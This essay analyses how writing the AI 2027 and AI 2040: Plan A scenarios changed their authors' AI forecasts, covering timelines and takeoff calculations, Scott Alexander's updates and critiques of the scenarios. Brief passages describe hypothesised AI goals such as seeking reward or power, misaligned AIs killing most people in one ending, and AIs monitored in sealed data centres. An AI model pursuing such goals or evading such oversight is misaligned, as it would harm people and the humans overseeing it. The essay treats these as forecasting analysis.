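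Most of the inputs to both versions were Lifland's own guesses, but he had never combined them before, so the results could still change his mind. He said the early versions gave shorter timelines than he expected, which means his guesses about the parts didn't fit his overall view. He found this inconsistency by adding up months, whereas scenario writers hope to find such problems by writing events out in order.

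Corrections to the model after publication moved its dates later, and by July 2025 he had gone back to 2033, citing the corrections as one reason. This supports his account because it suggests that the model had caused some of the earlier change in his forecast.

That leaves the three-year shift in Lifland's median between January and mid-2024. It is the most interesting shift for judging the effect of writing, because Lifland was drafting the story at the time, mostly by himself, and doesn't remember why his median moved. Spending months describing AGI in 2027 could well have made an early date seem less strange to him. But the only explanation he offers is the influence of the people around him. Kokotajlo, the story's other author, was one of those people, so even Lifland may not be able to separate Kokotajlo's influence from the effect of writing the story.

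Lifland's forecasts from before the project are a reason to be cautious about crediting the scenario with much of the change in his views. In 2021 his median was about 2060. By July 2022 it was 2050, after AIs did far better than he had predicted on two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, and by January 2024 it was 2038. His median therefore fell by twenty-two years in the roughly two and a half years before the project, then by seven in the project's fifteen months. Distant medians move more easily than near ones, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, his median was already falling when he started writing, and it didn't fall faster during the project.

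### Why the two forecasts converged

If the narrative had been the main influence, both authors' forecasts should have moved towards 2027 or stayed there. Instead, Kokotajlo's moved away from 2027 while Lifland's moved closer, which the narrative's influence can't easily explain.

A shared argument better explains why the two forecasts converged. Kokotajlo had expected AGI soon after AI systems beat the benchmarks, and an itemised list of everything still missing gave him a reason to move his date later. The same list gave Lifland, who had expected a long wait, a reason to move his date earlier, because his seven gaps added up to about three and a half years of work at the 2024 pace, and less with AI's help. Lifland's change accounts for seven of the eight years by which the difference between their forecasts shrank.

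FutureSearch used the same framework, but its overall forecast for a superhuman coder was 2033, three years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch roughly accepted the date for mastering RE-Bench but disagreed about the gaps between that milestone and a superhuman coder. Its forecasters worked independently, while Lifland and Jurkovic sometimes shared their reasoning. For large codebases, Jurkovic adopted both Lifland's estimate and his reasons for it.

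This makes ordinary deference a serious alternative to the argument as an explanation. Deference is also consistent with Lifland's timeline having shortened by three years by mid-2024, before he had an early version of the model to learn from. It fits Kokotajlo's change less well, because he credited an argument rather than a person's opinion, although Lifland was one of the two people who developed that argument.

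FutureSearch's forecasters used the model without writing the story, so they would be a useful comparison group for the effect of writing. But there is no forecast from before they saw the model. Their later date could mean that writing the story moved its authors' forecasts towards 2027, or that FutureSearch had always expected slower progress.

The AI Futures Project's published history covers only Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, not those of the other three authors, Larsen, Dean and Alexander. In the Astral Codex Ten launch post, Alexander wrote that the rest of the team, himself included, had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s and expected automation to go more slowly than in the story. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, one in which AI moves faster than in about four futures out of five. The post describes the three authors' views at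 launch, but without their forecasts from before the drafting, nobody can say whether those views had changed.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

Kokotajlo changed his median in February 2025, two months before publication. The authors considered moving the whole story back a year but decided against it, because it would have taken a lot of time and they thought the implications would be the same. Alexander said they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and it "would be annoying to change".

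Lifland said on AXRP that the team could adjust the scenario's figures for computing power without disturbing much else. Dates are harder to change because each stage depends on the earlier ones. In the story, a memo about a dangerous AI leaks in October 2027 and causes a public outcry, and the White House puts government officials on a committee overseeing the company that built it. If the authors had moved the leak to October 2028, it would have come a few weeks before a presidential election. They would have had to work out again how the president, Congress and the company would behave, and then redo everything that follows. Making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have caused similar trouble.

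Kokotajlo later said that he and his co-authors would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had persuaded them that 2027 was no longer plausible. A forecast that moved the median by a year but kept 2027 among the most likely years fell far short of that threshold. The late modelling could therefore have overturned the date, but in practice it could not have led to a smaller change.

The date in AI 2027 is Kokotajlo's median from early 2024. By the time the story was published in April 2025, that forecast was more than a year old and no longer the team's current estimate. He had made it before the team had most of its evidence.

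As with the dates, news changed one author's view of the race between AI companies, but the scenario stayed the same. In the scenario, the leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind it. One of the scenario's authors, apparently Kokotajlo, replied to a criticism of this lead in the comments under *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He said that over the previous six months he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised, partly because OpenAI had faltered, and he counted this against the scenario. He still thought the lead was a reasonable guess, since one company might pull ahead again within a few years.

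The forecasts therefore shaped the story more than the story shaped the forecasts, mainly early on. The authors took the date from Kokotajlo's median, the numbers from the first computing forecast, and the pace of the practice version from Davidson's model. Once the plot was in place, they added only dramatic new forecasts.

The plot could also have influenced the forecasts. Lifland chose many of the model's inputs by judgment when the draft already had the superhuman coder arriving in early 2027, and an author in that position might favor numbers that make the draft's date look plausible. Some evidence suggests the effect wasn't strong. Lifland published a median three years later than the story's date, and 2027 was also among the most likely years in the model when FutureSearch, which had no draft to defend, chose the inputs. But the framework came from two people close to the project,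 so this evidence doesn't rule the effect out.

The story's clearest influence on the forecasts was on the AIs' goals rather than on dates. The plot required the team to decide what the AIs wanted. Lifland told Filan on AXRP that they didn't know, so they wrote out a set of hypotheses, which became the supplementary forecast of AI goals, and then used the one they found most likely in the story. In that hypothesis, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence. The team left no record of what they would have predicted before the story raised the question.

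## AI 2027: Scott Alexander's changes of mind about how events would unfold

Alexander's recorded changes of mind are also about how events would unfold, not when. Soon after the launch he published *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a list of ten things he had "updated on after working on the scenario". It is the fullest such list from anyone who worked on *AI 2027*, but he gave no probabilities and didn't say what he had believed before he joined.

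Lifland told Filan that Alexander, who rewrote a few drafts including the last one, spent much less time on the project than anyone else on the team. In the Astral Codex Ten launch post, Alexander said he couldn't take credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing, and that he had been trying to absorb his colleagues' worldview "on a level deep enough to do it justice". When he went on a podcast with Kokotajlo to promote the scenario, he compared himself to a Hollywood actor discussing a famine with an aid expert.

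So Alexander seldom had to decide what happened next, which is the part of scenario writing that is supposed to expose bad assumptions. He did have to make each event believable to readers, and a writer who struggles to do that may notice a gap in the reasoning. But he was learning the subject from people who knew it better, and they could have taught him any of the ten points in conversation.

### The ten headings

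| Subject | What Alexander wrote | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI will alarm governments with hacking before it alarms them with bioterrorism | Changed belief |
| Geopolitical instability | A country about to lose the race to superintelligence may attack or seek a deal | Changed belief |
| Software-only takeoff | AIs could reach superintelligence in about a year without more computing power | Changed belief |
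| Open models | They will be too far behind to act as a check on the leading AIs | Changed belief |
| AI communication | Human control may depend on whether AIs think and talk in readable English | Changed belief |
| Insiders | A few people inside AI companies will decide whether AI is safe | Changed belief |
| Fast automation | Superintelligence could transform industry in about a year | Claim he doubted |
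| Special economic zones | AIs will build factories in areas exempt from normal regulations | Changed belief |
| Superpersuasion | AIs may become more persuasive than any human | Weak prediction |
| Key technologies | Society will depend on which inventions arrive first | Open question |

The sorting in the last column is approximate because Alexander described all ten as updates and often wrote "we predict" or "AI 2027 disagrees" where "I now think" would have been clearer. He did say that the opinions were his own and that his colleagues might not endorse them.

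The entry on key technologies consists almost entirely of questions. If AIs invent a reliable lie detector for humans, for example, rival governments might be able to trust each other's promises. But officials could lie to their own president and then send the president to take the test. Alexander noted that *AI 2027* is vague about society after superintelligence partly because so much depends on which of these inventions come first.

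The team argued about whether to include superpersuasion and "ended up weakly predicting it's possible". Alexander reasoned that charisma follows a bell curve, with someone like Bill Clinton at the far end. If the limit were just above Clinton's level, many charming people should be bunched up near it, as many athletes would be if nobody could run faster than 15 miles per hour. They aren't, so he thought the limit was probably much higher. Someone could think of this argument without writing a scenario, and Alexander said the plot would hardly change without superpersuasion.

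### Superintelligence from software alone

The software-only takeoff has the most reasoning behind it, and several of the other entries depend on it. People who expect a slow takeoff usually point to two bottlenecks: better AIs need more computing power, and automating the economy takes time because people have to build factories and change regulations. They expect a slow loop that could take decades, in which AIs get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the new chips to get a little smarter again.

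Alexander replied that AIs can improve without new chips, because better algorithms get more out of the old ones. He attributed about half of AI progress since 2020 to algorithms. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast while the supply of chips stayed fixed, AI would improve about five times as fast as it does now, because the half of progress that doesn't come from algorithms would stop.

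Sceptics answer that research on algorithms needs compute too. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and a million of them sharing the same computers would spend most of their time waiting. Smarter researchers might need fewer experiments, but in that case the explosion can't begin until AIs are smarter than human researchers.

Alexander thought this was "directionally correct" but too strong. He argued that extra intelligence and speed help in many small ways even when compute is fixed, and that these gains compound. He based this on the team's attempts to list the possible gains and on a survey in which AI researchers "mostly said somewhat faster" when asked how much AI helpers would speed up their work.

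Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the calculation behind this in *Takeoff Forecast*. They started with the story's superhuman coder of March 2027 and guessed that it would make coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, since people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. But a company could put all its compute into its most promising project without leaving the machines idle while the team wrote code. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruined a run, and test more things at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a range for each gain, made a deduction because copies of one AI share its blind spots, and got a speed-up of 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

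The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which is also as good as the best humans at choosing experiments. It works 30 times as fast as they do, and a company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. For this milestone they relied on surveys:

1. Six AI safety researchers said how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who use more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute.
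2. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. The gain is therefore 30 × 0.22, or about 7.
3. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by about 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by about 2.5.
4. Having so many near-identical researchers roughly halves the total, which comes to 26.

An outside report had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies a similar question. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted this average to 24, partly because the employees had imagined copies of everyone at their company rather than only the best researchers. They settled on 25. Their itemised method, which had given 5.8 for the coder, gave 417 for the researcher, but they set that figure aside because it felt too high.

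So getting from "somewhat faster" to 25 times faster took several adjustments. The five employees had also been told to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate, whereas Alexander wrote in his summary that compute stays the same.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimated how long human researchers would need to cross each gap without AI help, and ran a simulation in which the speed-up grows along the way:

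| Gap | Humans alone | Speed-up, from start to end | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

In the middle row, for example, 19 years of work at human speed would take about nine months at 25 times that speed and four weeks at 250 times. The simulated time, roughly four months, falls in between. Over all three gaps, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, thirteen months after the superhuman coder, compared with nine months in the story.

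This is Alexander's "one-year-or-so takeoff", but the 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. The critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* pointed out that the estimates for humans working without AI add up to well over a century, so the result depends on how much AI speeds up the work. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job you can't speed up limit how fast the whole job can go.

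Only the starting date in this calculation came from the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland recorded one change of mind while making the calculation, and it came from a survey. They had guessed that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress four times as fast as one whose researchers were all average. Then they asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and adopted the median answer, 6.25. The third step uses the square root of that figure, 2.5, for a company that starts with a mixture of researchers.

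If the takeoff needs only software, a data centre full of superintelligences will one day exist "in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Writing the story may have contributed the picture of what comes next, because an author has to describe that day, while a model can just give its date. Alexander concluded that forecasters should ask what full superintelligences would do to an ordinary human economy, rather than how slightly smarter AIs would gradually improve one that AIs had already improved. He thought special economic zones were a natural answer, since the AIs could fill a random desert with factories.

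### Beliefs about the order of events

Alexander argued that open models can't do much to restrain a superintelligence. The best ones were a year or two behind the leading companies' AIs, and the takeoff in the story lasts only a year or two, so when the leading AIs pass human level, open models are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025. He also argued that a fast takeoff leaves no time for a grassroots campaign or new laws, so safety depends on a company's leaders, its alignment team and whether ordinary employees protest. He concluded that safety-conscious people should perhaps be joining AI companies instead of leaving them, though he warned that he hadn't checked this with experts.

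Both conclusions follow from the takeoff forecast with a line or two of reasoning. A story makes the comparison between the two timescales harder to miss, but a chart would do the same.

The hacking entry is more likely to be something Alexander learned from the narrative. He had ordinary reasons for expecting hacking to come before bioweapons: AIs were improving especially quickly at coding, hackers don't need laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. But he then worked through the consequences. Governments would restrict open models that anyone could train to hack. Campaigners for a pause would lose support, because nobody would want to fall behind China's automated hackers. And by the time AIs could help make bioweapons, governments might already have rules in place. Someone estimating the two dangers separately could easily overlook that last benefit, because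 it depends on which comes first.

Even so, Alexander didn't say whether he worked this out while rewriting or heard it from a colleague. Dean's security forecast informed the story's cyberattacks. The team's tabletop exercises are another possible source for the geopolitical entries, since the AI 2027 website says the exercises open with China having already stolen the leading company's AI. Alexander directed readers to the supporting research for more detail on some of his updates, and said this research turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate.

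### The claim he still doubted

In the story, AIs automate most of the economy by about 2029. Alexander's main precedent was Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. A superintelligence could expect plenty of investment, and government support if China was close behind. It could also get factories, since OpenAI was worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. The argument is that if 1940s bureaucrats could manage this in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one.

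After setting all this out, Alexander admitted he was sceptical, although he could object only "based on vague heuristics" and thought his colleagues had researched the question carefully. He had rewritten the whole scenario more than once and still didn't accept its pace, which is some evidence against the worry that telling a story makes its author believe it. He may have partly changed his mind, since he included the claim in a list of updates, but he didn't say by how much.

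### What the AIs want

The forecast of the AIs' goals is easier to trace to the story, because the plot couldn't go ahead without a motive. Lifland told Filan that the team stood at a whiteboard a few times trying to settle what the AIs wanted at each point, and why. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, set out six possibilities for Agent-3, the AI in the story that does the work of human research engineers:

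- It follows the company's written rules.
- It does what the developers intended, even where the rules differ.
- It adopts a distorted version of the rules or intentions.
- It seeks reward, or a high score on whatever its training measures.
- It pursues things that went along with reward during training, including generally useful ones such as knowledge and power.
- It wants something else, such as a goal absorbed from internet text.

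There are objections to all of these goals. Training should push an AI towards seeking reward, because an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower. But people mostly don't end up wanting only reward, and it's unclear what such an AI would do once nobody was scoring it. The team chose knowledge and power for the story, but obeying the written rules would also have earned high scores in training, so an AI might just as well have come to value obeying them.

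Lifland recalled that the authors gave their favourite possibility a 10% or 20% chance, which is close to the 17% each would get if all six were equally likely. They had come up with several answers to a question they couldn't answer at first, but they didn't have much confidence in any of them.

The story also gave them a particular system to think about. It describes how Agent-3 is trained, with almost entirely automated scoring and about 95% of the research effort going into making it more capable. After the hypotheses appeared on LessWrong as *What goals will AIs have?*, one reader praised this concreteness but thought predicting the goals would take still more detail. Another objected that researchers would notice bad behaviour and change the training. The post's author first replied that this was outside the post's scope, but after talking to Lifland added that the reply had been an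 oversimplification.

Writing the scenario changed the team's views less on the larger question of whether the AIs would be misaligned at all. Lifland said misalignment was probably just the team's median view going in, and that "it's kind of hard to change your view". He still described himself as confused about how likely alignment was to go well.

### Alexander's views in June 2026

Alexander set out his forecasts in *My AI Opinions* (2026), fourteen months after *AI 2027* launched. He said his timelines hadn't changed since then, and quoted an earlier remark that there was only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as in the scenario.

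Alexander was less sure of the software-only takeoff than his 2025 list suggests. He favored Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, partly because Kokotajlo's seemed to need "a multi-step argument about why compute bottlenecks won't slow algorithmic progress" that he couldn't entirely follow. In 2025 he had presented that same argument as one that changed his mind. He now called the speed of AI self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and said self-improvement might fizzle out for lack of compute.

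He also gave a 25% chance that less than a year would pass between AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that plainly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine out of ten fields, and a 50% chance that less than four years would. His median wait for AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year was ten years. These milestones don't match the ones in *Takeoff Forecast*, but he clearly considered a one-year takeoff possible but faster than his central expectation. Perhaps he lost confidence in the argument after 2025, or perhaps he never fully believed it and had been explaining his colleagues' view, which would fit the 20% remark.

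A slower takeoff weakens his original case against open models, because a lag of a year or two matters less if the takeoff lasts four. He still expected them to drop out, but now because governments would ban them after the first AI disaster or because they would become too expensive. He also still doubted that automation would be fast, giving even odds that AI would take more than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of them.

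His view of insiders changed more. In 2025 he thought there was no time for a grassroots campaign. By June 2026 he saw a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed pause before it was too late to stop a hostile AI, and he was "nervously but committedly" supporting activism for one. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one applied only if events moved as fast as in the story.

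In June 2026, Alexander still described the first AI disaster that would frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks or the arrival of COVID as a future event, with a 50% chance of happening in time to serve as a warning. So by his account, AI hacking had not yet caused a public scare of that size. His 2025 claim was only that hacking should alarm governments before bioterrorism did, which didn't require such a scare.

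## Trying to write a good outcome: the AI 2027 slowdown ending and AI 2040

Lifland's best example of learning from the writing itself is an ending the *AI 2027* team couldn't write. The published scenario splits into two endings in late 2027, when a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep racing China. By then there are signs that the company's AIs are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the race continues and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. Lifland told Filan that the team also wanted to see what success would look like, and spent a while on an ending in which things go well even if solving alignment takes much longer than two or three months.

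None of the good outcomes they wrote seemed realistic, because of the geopolitics. In AI 2027, China has stolen the leading company's AI and is only a few months behind. The company can pause for those few months and keep its lead, but if it needs years, someone has to get China to stop too, in the middle of an arms race.

In the published ending, people have less time and need more luck. The committee votes to slow down, and the company uses its few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. Nobody has time to check properly whether the new AIs are aligned, but they seem to be, and luckily they are. The United States later makes a deal with China, whose AIs are misaligned. Lifland said that humanity "barely got by" in this version and that a few people might still end up with far too much power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), compared it to a "hail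 mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

Lifland called the failed attempt valuable, and his reason involved a particular problem in the plot, which is a good sign that the writing taught him something. But he didn't say that it had changed his or anyone else's probabilities. He said only that the authors gave the slowdown ending different chances of working, and that all of them would agree the people in it couldn't be confident. They may have suspected from the start that a long slowdown was unlikely.

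### What a failed story is evidence of

Authors may fail to write a plausible route to an outcome because the outcome is unlikely, because they don't know enough about the subject, or because they are demanding one detailed route to something that could happen in many ways.

How far the failure should move a forecast depends on how often the authors would have failed anyway. Suppose a team gives even odds that a realistic route to a long slowdown exists, and that it would fail to write a convincing story 90% of the time if there were no such route. If it would also fail 60% of the time when there was one, its failure should lower the chance of a route from 50% to 40%. If it would fail only 10% of the time when there was one, the chance should fall to 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

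Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, has argued that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project replied that it is very difficult if the scenario has to be coherent. The failed ending is more informative if Krier is right, because one failure means little when all such scenarios are hard to write.

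Giving the same task to people with different expertise could help separate the explanations. If diplomats and China specialists get stuck at the same step, and can explain why without referring to the story, the outcome probably is unlikely. If they get past it easily, the original authors lacked expertise. Psychologists have found that struggling to imagine an event can make people think it less likely, so the authors' own sense of implausibility isn't enough to show that the outcome is unlikely.

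Many historical events would have seemed implausible in a story written beforehand. Kokotajlo has compared the deal he wants with China to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1940, a story predicting that cooperation would have been hard to make believable, because the Soviet Union had been close to an ally of Nazi Germany and had attacked Poland and Finland. Soon afterwards, American and Soviet officials were constantly planning the war together.

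The authors could test whether the narrative form is too narrow by sketching many short routes instead of one long one, or by estimating the chance of the outcome without specifying a route. If there were twenty independent routes to a slowdown, each with a 2% chance, a story about any one of them would be unconvincing, but the chance that at least one would happen would be about one in three.

Readers face the same problem. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first thought that *AI 2040: Plan A* needed too many unlikely things to go right. Hobbhahn took this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, when the better conclusion was that the problem is hard and this was the best plan available.

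### A long slowdown with a wiser government

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is in effect a second attempt at the ending the team couldn't write. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean spent most of a year writing it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The announcement called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

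The authors could write this slowdown partly because they had changed what they let themselves assume. Lifland agreed with Filan's suggestion that the earlier ending had forecast what governments would do and wished for success on alignment, while the new scenario would do the reverse. Alexander, who contributed less this time and isn't a named author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but its rivals still have to behave believably.

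So the authors didn't have to explain why an American president would choose to slow down, but they did have to explain why China would agree. Alexander said this was one of the parts they spent the most time on. They argue that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for it, and that it shares American worries about social disruption and losing control of AI.

Critics still doubted that China would agree to the deal. One, whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought China might accept equality with America but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz doubted that even a wise American government could offer equality without getting a lot in return, though he added that such deals often look impossible until someone signs them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement objected that the plan would make ordinary Chinese people much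 richer while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it, and that the authors had treated "China" as a single actor with a single interest. Another commenter answered that those leaders could lose everything if America won the race.

This is modest evidence that a good outcome is hard to achieve, not just hard for the authors to imagine. They could write a long slowdown once they had assumed away the political obstacles in America, and outsiders still doubted the story's account of Chinese politics. But the authors had also given themselves an earlier warning, more time to negotiate and a year of extra research, so it is hard to tell which change made the new story possible. Few of the critics were China specialists, and Mowshowitz himself wanted more Chinese perspectives.

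### How one choice led to the next

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) pointed out that the basic idea, an arms control deal, is old and simple. Most of the authors' work went into making the deal hold for ten years.

In the story, the 2028 presidential election is largely about AI, and the new government settles on a deal with China. The two countries trace existing chips through their makers' sales records and move them to data centres that each can inspect. The authors estimate that they would find 98.5% of the chips. A cheating government could use the rest to build a dangerous AI in secret, which the authors think would take more than ten years. The countries therefore have to finish the alignment work before a hidden project could catch up.

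The companies also have to publish their research. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said they should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI. Outsiders could then check whether a company was taking risks, and competitors could catch up, so no single company would control the most powerful AIs. But a hidden project could also read the published research. The authors therefore want AI to improve mainly through more computing power, because a cheat can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm. One of them explained in the LessWrong comments that in the version where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

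Relying on more chips also means that if the deal collapses after several years, the race will resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before, and could go much faster. To prevent this, each country must be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. The authors suggest putting American ones in places such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in places such as Canada. A reader objected that Mongolia's electricity grid has a capacity of only about two gigawatts. An author replied that the new data centres would need new power stations wherever they were.

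In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at AIs about as capable as top human experts. These AIs do alignment research inside sealed data centres, where guards and other AIs watch them. People hand over control of things like nuclear weapons and go on to superintelligence only in 2040, once they are confident in the results.

### What the authors learned from a year of writing

In their response to Krier, the authors said they had often written up ideas they thought were good, then found that they were inconsistent with another part of the vision, "thus forcing us to choose". This is their most direct claim that the writing changed their views about which policies would work. They gave no examples, so they may not have had the conflict between open research and hidden projects in mind. Someone drafting a detailed treaty might also have noticed these conflicts without writing a story. But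 the story also dates events, which makes it harder to ignore how long a hidden project takes or how long a deal is likely to last.

The authors give Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo recorded on 27 and 28 July. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo expected that people would not solve these problems in time. Alexander gave a higher figure of 40% in June, but it was for any well-designed pause by the United States and China, not just Plan A.

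None of the authors seems to have published a similar estimate before they started. They could have become more hopeful by working out a believable deal, or less hopeful by seeing how many things it required.

Dean spent a year writing about the policy, but changed his mind about one mechanism only after publication, when a podcast interviewer challenged it. The authors had hoped that requiring companies to publish their discoveries would give them less reason to look for new algorithms. The interviewer pointed out that researchers like to publish, so openness might attract them. According to a commenter who worked on the podcast, Dean found this compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithms would "need to come from the regulatory side".

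Dean's concession matters because another reader found the regulators hard to believe and replied with a short scenario. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about its training data, and academics notice that its AI seems smarter than the tests suggest. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. The president eventually has to threaten other leaders over a safety score that few people understand.

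The reader concluded that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. The sketch is satirical, and regulators with good AI assistants might do better. But a different writer tried to work out one step of the plan and couldn't, which is the sort of test the failed *AI 2027* ending needed.

Readers also noticed a gap that writing the story year by year hadn't made the team deal with. In the last part, superintelligences help to settle difficult moral questions, and one reader asked how the AIs had become good at philosophy. An author agreed that this might not happen by default and wished the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully".

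### Plan A or a longer halt

The authors also describe a Plan S, for "shut it all down", in which governments stop AI development for much longer. They preferred Plan A mainly because they expect a deal to weaken or collapse eventually. Lifland has put the risk of a deal seriously declining within five years at roughly 35–40%. If the risk stayed the same for the next five years, a deal would have only about a 40% chance of lasting ten years without serious decline.

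Lifland thought the risk of the deal collapsing favoured using the time to build more capable AIs that could help with alignment. If Plan S broke down after three years, people would have gained time but much less research than under Plan A. He also thought better AIs might help to keep the deal stable, although he wasn't confident of this. The choice between the plans therefore depends heavily on an uncertain forecast of whether the deal would last, and he thought Plan S might be better if the risk of collapse were very low.

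In the LessWrong comments, one of the authors said that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". A reader suggested going further and destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that companies would need ten or twenty years to restart the race. An author called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure", but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if everyone else had given up theirs. The reader answered that the chips would wear out in about five years and that spies would probably find the project first.

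These replies show how unsure the authors were about their recommendation, but not that it changed. There is no earlier ranking of the two plans to compare the replies with, and the authors had included Plan S in the scenario before any reader brought it up.

### A paid critic and the authors' replies

The project also paid for criticism during the writing. Richard Ngo consulted part-time for about a year, mostly finding faults in the scenario and suggesting improvements. He said the authors had addressed some of his points but not others, and they asked him to publish the rest alongside the launch. His work must therefore have changed the text, but he didn't list the points they had accepted, so it is unclear whether his criticism changed anyone's beliefs.

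Ngo advised removing every date after the deal, to make clear that the pace should depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in alignment and what people vote for. He worried that with "2040" in the title, many people would hear only that the authors wanted to hand power to AIs by that year. The authors turned down his advice, and Mowshowitz thought a scenario without dates would have attracted even more criticism. But the 2040 date is not a forecast, and it is not quite a recommendation either. In Astral Codex Ten's introduction, Alexander admitted that the intelligence explosion follows so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He thought that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

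Ngo's broader complaint was that readers couldn't tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. He wanted a far slower handover, and he couldn't tell whether the authors disagreed with him or just thought a slower one was politically impossible. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. When Krier made a similar complaint, the authors said they wished they "could have done better here", but they thought the format made some confusion unavoidable.

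They conceded less about the speed of AI progress. Ngo thought they had accepted a fast takeoff too uncritically, since AIs had done far better on tests than their effects on the world would suggest. He expected control over AI to become about as important as control over the American or Chinese military, but thought this would take ten to twenty years. Kokotajlo was sympathetic to Ngo's criticisms in general but rejected this one. He pointed out that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that using AIs to speed up AI research was itself an important effect on the world.

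Ngo also objected to building the scenario around a race with China. He expected AI to cause so much trouble inside both countries that their governments would become cautious anyway, and he warned that talk of a race could help start one. He argued that any treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation. According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race.

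Less than three weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo had moved closer to Ngo's position. Rodriguez and Cox reported that he now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow if American progress did. His recommendation had changed, and the belief behind it weakens the scenario's premise that America can't safely slow down without a deal. Kokotajlo didn't say when he formed that belief, or whether it came from Ngo, other readers or working on the plan.

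## AI 2027: errors and missing mechanisms found after publication

Within three months of *AI 2027*'s release, two readers found serious faults in its timelines model. Peter Johnson, a commenter on LessWrong, ran the published code with deliberately strange inputs and got results that made little sense. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal posted a critique nearly as long as the forecast. The authors paid each of them $500.

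Both focused on the simpler of the model's two versions, which extends METR's trend in time horizons. They mainly criticized the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The authors called this curve "superexponential" because it grows faster than an exponential, and Lifland had given it a 45% chance.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasters started the curve at a horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the second doubling takes about 4 months and the third about 3.6. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

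T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months.

With d at 0.9, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as the doublings pile up, and the total never exceeds T / (1 − d), which is 45 months. In working years of 2,000 hours, the curve looks like this:

| Doublings | Months from the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | About 130 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | About 134,000 working years |
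| Unlimited | 45 | Infinite |

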